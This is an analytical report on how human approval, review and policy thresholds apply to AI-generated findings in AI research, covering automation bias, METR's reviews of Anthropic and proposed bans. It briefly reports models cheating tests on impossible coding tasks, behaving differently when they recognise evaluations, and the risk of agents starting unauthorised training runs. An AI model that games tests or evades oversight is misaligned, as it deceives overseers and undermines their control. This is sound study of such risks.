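The paper contains no measurements, but later evidence supports part of the argument about speed. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do the engineering but lacked the judgement that their human graders had. OpenAI's agents often needed help to complete long tasks. In the NanoGPT speedrun, human work kept producing improvements for longer than agents' work did.

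In the invented cycle with fast labour and 30-day training, the ten days people take lengthen each cycle from 36 days to 46. People make up for this delay if their involvement brings at least 28 percent more improvement per cycle (46/36 is about 1.28). Once training takes five days, the extra improvement needed rises to 91 percent. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more skills, which would make it increasingly difficult for people to contribute that much.

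Their argument also concerns people who contribute ideas and judgement, so it gives no reason to think that having someone approve a finished proposal speeds anything up.

### The pressure to shorten or remove human steps

As the rest of the cycle speeds up, a company gains more by cutting the time people take. It can save time without giving up their judgement, for example by having them answer agents' questions sooner or review early results while other experiments run. He and colleagues advise companies to plan their review capacity and decide in advance which changes may go through without a person. Reviewers could then focus on the changes that need their attention, rather than becoming so overloaded that they may approve whatever comes next.

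Companies have already automated some human work. OpenAI's researchers used to bring technical problems to other teams' office hours, but attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Little seems to have been lost, because a researcher can quickly tell whether a fix has worked.

Some software developers want to remove human code review as well. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that StrongDM tells its agents "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Critics question the quality of the resulting code or insist that a person must remain responsible for accepting it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise as AI took over more reviewing. This gives some support for automation, but reversals would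 not reveal unnoticed defects or code that had become harder to maintain.

Choosing research questions may be the next step that people hand over to AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Evidence from mid-2026 suggests that handing over this step early could waste more time than it saves, because agents pursued weak ideas for days. That would change if newer models learned to recognise dead ends.

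Of the human steps, approving large training runs probably delays the cycle least, since such runs are few and other work can continue in the meantime. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59 percent within a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity while people decided what to allow, so the total in the workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. Astra's development may still have slowed.

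## What can a person check before applying a finding?

Approval of a finding can reflect very different amounts of checking. A person may sign off because she has read a summary and sees no reason to object. She may rerun the test to confirm that the score improved. Or she may understand why the change works and what else it alters in the successor. Signing off takes seconds, confirming a score takes as long as the test, and understanding a change can take from an hour to months.

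### A filter that raises the score

Suppose the laboratory with the learning-rate schedule now wants better post-training data. An agent proposes deleting every example answer that a small model rates as unhelpful. The head of training reads that the change "removes low-quality answers", finds this sensible and approves it. The filter and its figures are hypothetical.

A more careful colleague confirms that the score rises from 72.0 to 74.5 percent. The test has 1,000 questions with four possible answers each, and a model may decline to answer. She repeats the training with different random starting values and writes new questions, and the improvement holds every time.

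Neither of them has asked why it happens. The small model rates "I don't know" as unhelpful, so the filter has deleted nearly every such answer, and the new model has learned to guess. On the 100 questions the old model declined, guessing among four options gets about 25 right and 75 wrong.

| | Old data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 720 | 745 |
| Wrong answers | 180 | 255 |
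| Declined | 100 | 0 |
| Points, with one for each correct answer | 720 | 745 |
| Points, minus a third for each wrong answer | 660 | 660 |

A person who read fifty of the deleted examples would probably notice the pattern. She could then test her explanation by subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer, so that blind guessing adds nothing to the score on average. With this penalty, both models score 660, so the new one has no more knowledge than the old one. It may also be a worse research assistant, because it will give a confident answer about an unclear experiment when it should recommend another run.

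People rarely understand a training change completely. Google's researchers, for example, recommended Swish largely because it worked in many networks. A workable standard is that the reviewer can predict a result she has not yet seen, as with the penalty for wrong answers. Some changes require less understanding than others. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule alters only how a chip divides up a multiplication, so a reviewer can check most of what matters by measuring its speed on new cases. A change to the training data requires more understanding because it can affect anything the successor does.

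An AI system's findings can be harder to understand than a colleague's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyses discussions among software developers, reports that AI-written code often arrives without a design rationale. Reviewers have no human author to ask, so they have to work out what the code is meant to do before they can judge whether it succeeds.

### What would make human approval meaningful?

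In 2024, scientists proposed that no AI should improve itself without human approval and assistance, but they did not specify how much the approver must know. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for "meaningful human approval" remain unclear. They do not define such approval either, but they recommend four minimum safeguards.

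Developers should have two of these in place by the time AI agents automate most of their internal research and engineering:

- They should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe.
- They should have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.

The other two should be ready before AI agents can improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, with little computing power and little human help:

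- Developers should rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge or grow through AI-accelerated research.
- They should have enough security to stop outsiders, staff and AI systems from stealing critical software, including model weights.

Only the safeguard about understanding concerns what an approver must know, and it requires much more than a signature or a confirmed score. Clymer and colleagues write that developers should know the facts and "fully understand" how their models are developed. They also advise against relying on AI to assess safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust it. The requirement to understand covers only safety-critical details, so it would not apply to the tiling rule. The data filter is harder to classify, because someone has to understand roughly what it does before she can tell whether it affects safety.

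The deadline for the first two safeguards may already have passed at some companies. Clymer and colleagues count research as mostly automated once giving up AI agents would reduce a laboratory's productivity more than dismissing half its engineers and researchers. If staff are interchangeable, that happens when agents double productivity, an uplift of two. Kwa's estimates for Anthropic's researchers are around two or higher. However, Clymer and colleagues offer their thresholds as aids to discussion, not as binding rules.

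### How closely do people check what AI gives them?

An approver may be able to understand a finding but not try to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An approver of the data filter could easily miss the deleted "I don't know" answers this way, since the agent's summary did not mention them.

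The evidence closest to a laboratory's decision to adopt a finding comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, with 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Between the first tenth of reviews and the last, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

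Reviewers on the same projects did not become more lenient towards people. They approved 37.8 percent of human authors' changes in January and 29.1 percent in June. Their approval rate for agents' changes was 30.7 percent in January, and by June it was about ten percentage points higher than the rate for human changes.

Yu and colleagues think that habit and a growing workload explain this better than well-founded trust does. They acknowledge that they did not measure code quality, and all the agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and would also have found less to comment on. The changes stayed about the same size, which rules out only the explanation that agents had moved to smaller tasks.

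In an experiment, researchers know which code is wrong, so they can measure how well people review code separately from how good the code is. Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision. Some saw simple code and others complex code, and the revision was labelled as either human or AI. People accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The researchers could not establish that the label made a difference. People may therefore be more likely to accept mistakes in work that is hard to check, whether it comes from a human or an AI, which is a concern for research findings that are more complicated than a short piece of code.

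### Wrong advice and lost doubt

A reviewer who says "I don't know whether this will hold in the full run" gives the laboratory a reason to run another test. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on how AI advice affects such answers. The 3,132 participants answered six difficult questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

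In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6 percent. In another experiment, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 with AI, although the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. Money helped only a little. When participants won ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and saw a reminder before every question, those with AI declined 8 percent of the questions instead of 2, while those without AI declined 41 percent.

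These were trivia questions with small rewards, and a researcher who reviews training changes for a living knows more and has more at stake. But a similar pattern appeared with reasoning puzzles, where participants could have worked out the answer. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments with 1,372 people, in which the researchers secretly controlled whether the AI was right. In the first, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people who had no AI when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The difference between the two AI conditions was large by the usual convention (Cohen's h = 0.81). Using the AI also made people more confident, even after it had led them into errors.

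Experts also accept wrong advice from AI, though it can still help them overall. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8 percent unaided to 82.6 percent with a language model. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the advice 65 percent of the time. Physicians resisted 92 percent of wrong advice when it had no supporting citation, but only 35 percent when it had one. They also accepted 77 percent of correct advice with a citation, compared with 34 percent without one.

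A test score attached to a training change is real evidence, as a citation often is, but both may discourage a reviewer from asking what they leave out.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure for pathology. Medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 percent, then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7 percent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it does not contradict the physicians' much higher rate of accepting the AI's advice when it was wrong.

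Software developers report being stricter with AI-written code than with human code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking the same questions about human and AI-written pull requests. Almost 44 percent would block an AI's change if they were still unsure about it, compared with 19 percent for a person's. More than half said their own reasoning through critical cases would be sufficient evidence for AI-written code, compared with 28.5 percent for human code. Fewer accepted test coverage as sufficient for AI-written code than for human code. Developers seem to want to understand AI-written code rather than rely on a score.

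These answers describe what people believe they do, but they may still be consistent with the GitHub data. At first, reviewers in that data approved fewer changes from agents than from people. Later, either the reviewers became less cautious as they gained experience, or the agents earned their trust. Nobody has run a similar study on training changes at an AI laboratory, where a bad finding could affect every user of the successor.

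### Do easy checks favour capability?

In the example, the test gave points for correct answers but not for honesty about what the system didn't know. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that this imbalance exists throughout AI research. Capability means what a system can do, and researchers can often score it automatically by checking whether code runs or whether answers to mathematics problems are correct. Alignment means that a system behaves as people intend. It includes properties such as not deceiving people and accepting correction, which are hard to define and harder to score.

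Alignment scores are also less reliable because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Measurements of the model's internal activity showed signs of such recognition in 29 percent of transcripts, but the model mentioned it in only about 1 percent.

If a laboratory adopts whatever raises a score, it will quickly apply most useful capability findings. Alignment findings will either wait for slow human judgement or be accepted on weaker evidence. A larger share of capability findings than of alignment findings would then reach each successor, which could gain more in ability than in trustworthiness even if a person approved every change.

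In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute add a reason why human judgement may not correct this. They point out that developers train models partly on human approval. On tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, this training makes research look right to reviewers whether or not it is, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people are least likely to catch. This can happen without any intent to mislead, though an AI system's advice could also be deliberately flawed.

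The best reply to Lermen is that people can check some alignment research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is optimistic about automating the parts that researchers can evaluate by experiment or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. A laboratory could do much of this work first and use the results to help automate the more conceptual research. In the data-filter example, the laboratory had not counted wrong answers, though anyone who suspected guessing could count them as easily as correct ones.

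Capability is also harder to score than Lermen suggests. There is no reliable automatic score for the ability to choose a good research question, for example. Scores on coding tasks can mislead too. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks. Easy checks therefore mainly help improve the capabilities that tests cover, and may do little to improve the research judgement that a self-improving laboratory needs most.

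Carlsmith's plan still depends on knowing when the results of an experiment on a safe, weaker system apply to a more powerful one. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that this is difficult because some alignment work may have no outcome that people can safely observe. A laboratory that wrongly believes its model is a better programmer will find out when the code fails, but one that wrongly believes a powerful model is safe may find out only when the model does harm. Lermen's imbalance is therefore smaller for experimental work than he implies, but it probably remains for the safety judgements that matter most.

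### What a quick human step can still provide

An approver who understands little about a change can still refuse it because of something like a failed test, a colleague's doubt or an unexplained result. One opportunity to veto at the start of a large run covers every change in that run and takes almost no time if nobody uses it.

The step also creates a record of changes, with dates, reasons and test results. If users complain months later that the successor confidently states falsehoods, staff could use the record to trace the problem to the filter within hours. Staff also have to record which parts came from AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help. It also distinguishes between knowing where code came from and having someone accountable for it.

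A named person can supply that accountability. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29 percent of developers gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI's change, about twice the share who gave it for a human's change. Responsibility may make the approver more careful, since the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. But money had a small effect in the film experiments, which suggests that responsibility alone will not make her careful enough. If she must answer for hundreds of changes she had no time to examine, the company mainly gains someone to blame.

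Finally, a short review may reveal an error. Suppose that a run includes 40 changes, two of them harmful, and that a reviewer who spends five minutes on a harmful change has a one-in-four chance of recognising it. Spending five minutes on each of the 40 changes takes a little over three hours and gives the reviewer a 44 percent chance (1 − 0.75²) of catching at least one of the harmful ones.

The reviewer can improve her chances of catching a bad finding by deciding what she thinks before she reads the agent's case. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research showing that people rely less on bad advice when they have to decide before they see it. Explanations from the AI help when checking them is easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase overreliance. For the data filter, the reviewer could write down which kinds of answer she expects it to delete and then open a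 sample.

A quick approval does harm if colleagues mistake it for a thorough one and skip their own checks. The record should therefore state what the approver did, such as reading the summary, rerunning the test or looking through fifty deleted answers.

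## How do rules and proposals treat findings that people apply?

Suppose a frozen assistant suggests a better learning-rate schedule, a researcher tests it, and the head of training adopts it for the successor. Whether a rule covers this case depends on what triggers it. Some rules apply only if nobody approved the change, others apply once progress becomes unusually fast because of AI, and others apply whenever anyone works on more powerful AI.

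### Red lines that depend on human approval

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed limits that no AI system should cross. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". The limit also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Without that clause, a developer could argue that the assistant never improved itself, because the successor shares no weights with it. The red line still permits the new schedule, because people approved it and did part of the work.

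It may also permit much of the direct route. An agent could run an entire post-training project and still comply if someone approved the project and helped in some way. The signatories did not specify how much help is enough, and Clymer and colleagues noted that nobody has settled what makes approval meaningful. A-Evolve-Training, the system that improved a model over several weeks with no person in the loop, is a borderline case. People had set its objective and the range of changes it could try, which might count as approval in advance.

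Under this wording, no system should be *able* to improve itself without approval. Telling agents not to start unauthorised training runs would therefore not be enough, and a laboratory would have to withhold the permissions they need to do so.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, urged governments to reach an international agreement on such limits by the end of 2026. Its examples include AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Under this version, human authorisation would be enough without human assistance, and the word "significantly" excludes small improvements. Bengio, who also signed the Beijing statement, writes on the campaign's website that such limits are "a crucial step towards preventing unacceptable AI risks".

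The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes harmful uses of AI by people from harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The red lines on improvement concern autonomous behaviour, so a researcher who takes an AI's advice does not cross them. The European Union's AI Act has a similar focus. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists the Act among the texts that treat AI-built AI as a key concern, and one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) mentions the risk of models "training other models". That phrase describes the direct route and does not cover a model that merely suggests how people should train its successor.

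*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. One of its rules is "No AIs improving AIs". Taken literally, this rule would forbid an agent to train a successor even if a manager had approved the run, whereas the Beijing red line would allow an approved run. It is less clear whether the rule forbids people to apply the AI's learning-rate schedule. If "improving" means changing the weights, people improved the successor and the rule allows the schedule. If supplying the idea is enough, the AI improved the successor, and the rule would forbid much of what large AI companies now do.

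### Is a signature enough?

One objection to these red lines is that a person who only approves AI decisions may slow the process very little. In the earlier example based on Burtsev's model, a two-week approval step that passed everything lowered the growth rate of an extra advance by only about 7 percent. A laboratory in a hurry could make approval much faster and still comply with the rule, even if its models supplied nearly all the ideas, tests and judgements behind each successor.

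A regulator could instead limit how autonomous AI research may be. Anthropic already measures this on a scale described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.

In August 2026, a ban on AL5 work would have affected none of the areas that Anthropic measured. A ban starting at AL4 would have affected 26 percent of its AI research and development, and a ban on all collaboration with AI would have affected more than 90 percent. The regulator would have to choose between a rule that changes nothing today and one that stops a large part of current work. It would also need a better way to rate the work, because Anthropic used its own models to do so.

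Another option is to limit what a model can do, however its developers made it. A regulator might test models on long practical tasks, such as running a small business or managing a software project, and forbid any model that scores above a certain level. It would then not matter where the learning-rate schedule came from. But the laboratory would have to build the dangerous model before anyone could test it, whereas a rule about research methods can apply earlier.

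The best defence of the approval rule is that it is easy to enforce. Inspectors can ask who approved a training run, when, and which changes it included. If the company can't answer, it has broken the rule, and nobody has to estimate how much AI sped up the research. Governments that distrust one another may also find it easier to agree on this rule than on a statistical measure.

This is a good reason to have the rule, but it doesn't answer the objection about speed. An approval requirement can preserve a person's power to say no, but it limits the pace only if people use that power or take time to decide.

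### Company thresholds based on the pace of progress

The largest developers have safety policies that set thresholds for AI research and commit the company to further precautions when a threshold is reached. According to Transformer, OpenAI warned in its first such framework, in 2023, that a model that improves itself could cause a burst of progress too fast for people to anticipate or react to. If speed is the danger, it makes sense to measure speed and to count AI's contribution whether or not people applied it.

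Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does this in the version that took effect in July 2026. As Cotra summarises it, the company reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating AI research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

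The learning-rate schedule would count towards this threshold if it made models improve faster. One schedule could not double the pace, but hundreds of findings together might, even if people reviewed each one. It is arguable whether a suggestion counts as "automating AI research", since it automates only part of the work. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold although its staff still run the research, so she does count help of this kind.

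The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024. This includes the indirect route, where people apply the model's findings, since an assistant's value lies in what people do with its work.

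The "Critical" level requires either an agent that surpasses human research scientists or sustained progress fast enough to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A company could meet the speed test even if people applied every finding. But a company that had doubled its pace, as Anthropic appears to have done, would still be far below that threshold.

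Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework set one threshold for fully automating a research team's work and another for using AI to make progress substantially faster than historical rates. Findings that people apply count towards the second, but the company has to decide what "substantially" means. In September 2026, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It is unclear from that remark whether Google considers the second threshold reached.

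A company can normally still adopt its AI's findings after crossing a threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development and to make its AI harder to steal. OpenAI's Critical level is stricter because it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This halt applies to all development, not specifically to the use of AI findings.

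### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are not causing unacceptable danger. METR has reviewed the parts on automated research, and its criticism of the February 2026 report shows how easily a company can overlook the indirect route.

In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative. More fundamentally, its argument overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before it could automate it completely. A model that only makes suggestions could contribute to such a speed-up.

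On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It drew reassurance from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, but METR still judged, in an updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

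Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (August 2026), lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's policy. In it, Anthropic states that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", which put it below the threshold.

METR published its review of that judgement on 5 November, after its eleven weeks at the company. It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR thought this crossing plausible even though Anthropic had told it that AI was mainly assisting staff. A threshold based on pace can therefore take effect while people are still in charge, when every approval-based red line would permit what the company was doing.

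### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Rodriguez reports that METR analysed Anthropic's private data and calculated that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. That is slightly less than a factor of two, but nobody can measure the pace precisely enough for the difference to matter. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the test scores support only a factor of about 1.4, because one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump.

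Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the test scores. Readers therefore cannot check whether that evidence answers Ord's objection.

Whether a company has reached the threshold also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Suppose a company used to gain an average of 15 index points a year, with a sustained peak of 18, and now gains 30. Its progress is twice as fast as the average but only 1.67 times as fast as the peak, so it could either announce that it had reached the threshold or deny it.

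Measuring the pace of progress can also reveal a speed-up too late. If a company's pace suddenly triples and the company averages over the past twelve months, the average reaches twice the old pace only after six months. In those six months, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in eighteen months at the old pace. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem, because a doubling that the company expects also counts.

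In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, Cotra argued from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. In a statement reported by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, promised a report that would include where the company stood relative to its policy.

Rodriguez reports that, in a later version of the filing, Anthropic says it has crossed its threshold, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. The company said it was evaluating the implications but had not said what it would do. The filing supports METR's judgement about the threshold, though it does not confirm that the July models had crossed it.

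### Who can check the pace?

An outside judgement like METR's currently depends on the company's consent, and the company decides how much outsiders see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, but describes the arrangement as far less independent than bank supervision. State laws and agreements with the White House are developing slowly.

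Access also varies between reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report for METR. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the other data that their colleagues received for the review of automated research. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

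Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body, may request an external review of a risk report, but thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that it did not do so for the August report. After METR published its findings, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company's evidence. A subpoena could give lawmakers the redacted data without revealing it to competitors, but it would show the pace of AI R&D at only one point in time, and that pace may change within months.

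### Bans on research into more powerful AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to ban research into more powerful AI. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. Under such a ban, the new learning-rate schedule would be illegal whether a person or an AI proposed it, even if people approved it, so regulators would not have to work out how much AI had contributed.

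*Why a research ban?*, a page on the book's companion website If Anyone Builds It, explains that controlling computer chips would not be enough because better algorithms can achieve the same result with less hardware. It gives the example of a 2017 paper whose algorithm made it practical to train useful language models on specialised commercial chips. If a future discovery made it possible to train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would have to monitor far more people and would probably fail sooner. Nobody knows whether AI needs one more breakthrough or five before it can build smarter AI by itself, so MIRI does not consider any further breakthrough safe.

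MIRI concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might form underground networks. It still expects a ban on publishing new algorithms to deter nearly all companies and "perhaps 99.9 percent of people", leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. The figure is a guess, but a ban could slow research a great deal without stopping everyone. Large training runs need expensive data centres, and few companies would build them for an openly criminal project.

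The identity of the remaining 0.1 percent matters more. In an interview with Transformer, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations. If nearly all of them obeyed the law, progress could slow sharply. But frozen models could take over some of the work of those who stopped. A small illegal group running a capable model on its own computers could ask it for training methods and test them on small networks without the model's developer seeing the questions. Such a group will need fewer human experts as AI becomes more useful for research.

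The objection based on liberty is that the ban would make it a crime to publish certain mathematics and code. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption software, a United States appeals court held in 2000 that the constitution's protection of free speech covers source code. That protection has limits, and American law has long restricted information about nuclear weapons. MIRI compares illegal AI research to enriching uranium in a garage. But enrichment needs equipment that investigators can find, while the Lion optimizer is short enough, at three lines, for someone to memorise. Enforcing a ban on such ideas could require monitoring scientists' conversations as well as their computers.

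MIRI calls the situation "very bad news" and does not present the restrictions as desirable in themselves. Disagreement over them therefore depends largely on how likely people think it is that further progress will kill everyone. Those who think it likely may accept heavy restrictions on research, as most people do for nuclear weapons, while those who think the chance is remote will find them far out of proportion to the danger. Even someone who accepts MIRI's estimate of the danger could reject the ban if it would only push research into secret laboratories or countries that did not take part.

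Another practical problem is deciding which research to ban. A better learning-rate schedule may help train a chatbot, but it may also help train a weather model or a system that reads medical scans. A ban on all such methods would therefore stop much useful research, while one limited to tests on very large models would miss discoveries such as Lion, which came from searches on small tasks.

### A waiting period for new models

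In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a narrower rule that depends on the subject of the work. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site critical of the company, reports that Anthropic's staff must now wait 14 days before using a new model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every leading American laboratory and to let a qualified agency extend it.

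This rule covers findings that people apply. During the waiting period, the researcher may not use the new model to find a learning-rate schedule, even if she intends to check and approve the result herself. She may still use an older model, and she may use the new one once the period ends. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". The waiting period would apply well before AI reached that point.

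The rule also depends on definitions that a company could stretch. Someone must decide whether a model advances the frontier, when its training ended, and whether a question about training efficiency belongs to safety research. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan relies on trustworthy regulators and that established companies could write the rules to keep out competitors. The plan would also bind only American laboratories. Amodei's proposal includes evaluators inside the companies, who could check how staff used a new model, but they would have no access to laboratories in China.

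### Coverage, measurement and safety research

The table compares how the main kinds of rule treat the learning-rate schedule. The last column assumes that governments or companies enforce each rule as written.

| Trigger | A person adopts the model's schedule | What an inspector must establish | Effect on safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human approval (Beijing red line, Global Call) | Permitted | Who approved the change or training run | Small, unless approval becomes a long review |
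| Pace of progress (company thresholds) | Permitted, but counts towards the threshold | Current pace, earlier pace and AI's share of the increase | Depends on what the company must do next |
| Any research into more powerful AI (MIRI) | Forbidden | Whether the work could make AI more powerful | Large wherever safety research also improves AI |
| A new model's use in research on successors (Anthropic's wait) | Delayed if a new model made the suggestion | Which model staff used, when and for what | Small, because safety work is exempt |

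A general ban on using AI for AI research could considerably harm safety research, which also uses AI. Business Today reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research, and about 12 percent of the computing power for the AI-driven part of that research. The company calls these estimates conservative. They suggest that, measured by computing power, safety researchers rely on AI at least as much as their colleagues do, though safety research also depends on human expertise that computing power does not measure.

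An exemption protects this work only if people can tell it apart from research on capabilities. A test that detects when a model is guessing could make the successor more honest, but it could also help the company choose better training data and build a more capable model. Staff have a reason to describe mixed projects as safety work if the company alone decides what qualifies, but requiring a regulator to decide each case may itself cause delay.

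Requiring the same thorough approval for every change can burden safety research, because reviewers are likely to pass easily scored capability findings first. This would worsen the imbalance that Lermen describes. Setting different requirements for different kinds of finding could reduce that imbalance, but it would make the rule more complicated and harder to enforce.

Governments and companies have not agreed on which trigger to use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to develop practical thresholds and responses, describes a lack of consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute expects recursive self-improvement to emerge from many improvements that build on one another rather than a single breakthrough. Under a rule that treats each finding separately, reviewers could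 approve all of them without anyone noticing their combined effect.

Approval records could help solve this problem if they listed each AI-made finding used in a training run, with its measured benefit. Evaluators could then estimate how much of a company's progress came from AI without relying on staff surveys. The estimate would still miss some effects, such as bad ideas that AI persuaded people to drop. But it would connect a rule that inspectors can easily check to the change in pace that the company thresholds are meant to detect.

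## Could limits on the use of findings slow the cycle?

Anthropic's 14-day rule bars staff from using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, but exempts safety research. If safety findings also raise capability, the exempt research can still produce some of that improvement.

### How a safety method became a commercial one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as alignment research. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems towards goals that nobody could write down as a formula. In their method, a person looks at two examples of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each example a score, r, so that

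probability that a person prefers A to B = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that a person will choose A about 73 percent of the time. The main system then trains to get high scores. Christiano and colleagues used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define.

The same method made language models much better at doing what users ask. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT later that year, and other companies soon made it a standard part of training. RLHF mostly brought out abilities the models already had, but an assistant that follows instructions is more useful for building its successor.

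How much RLHF sped up the field is open to dispute. Christiano later argued that companies could have gotten much of the benefit from simpler methods and would have turned to something like RLHF anyway as models improved. If he is right, the spillover brought the change forward only a little.

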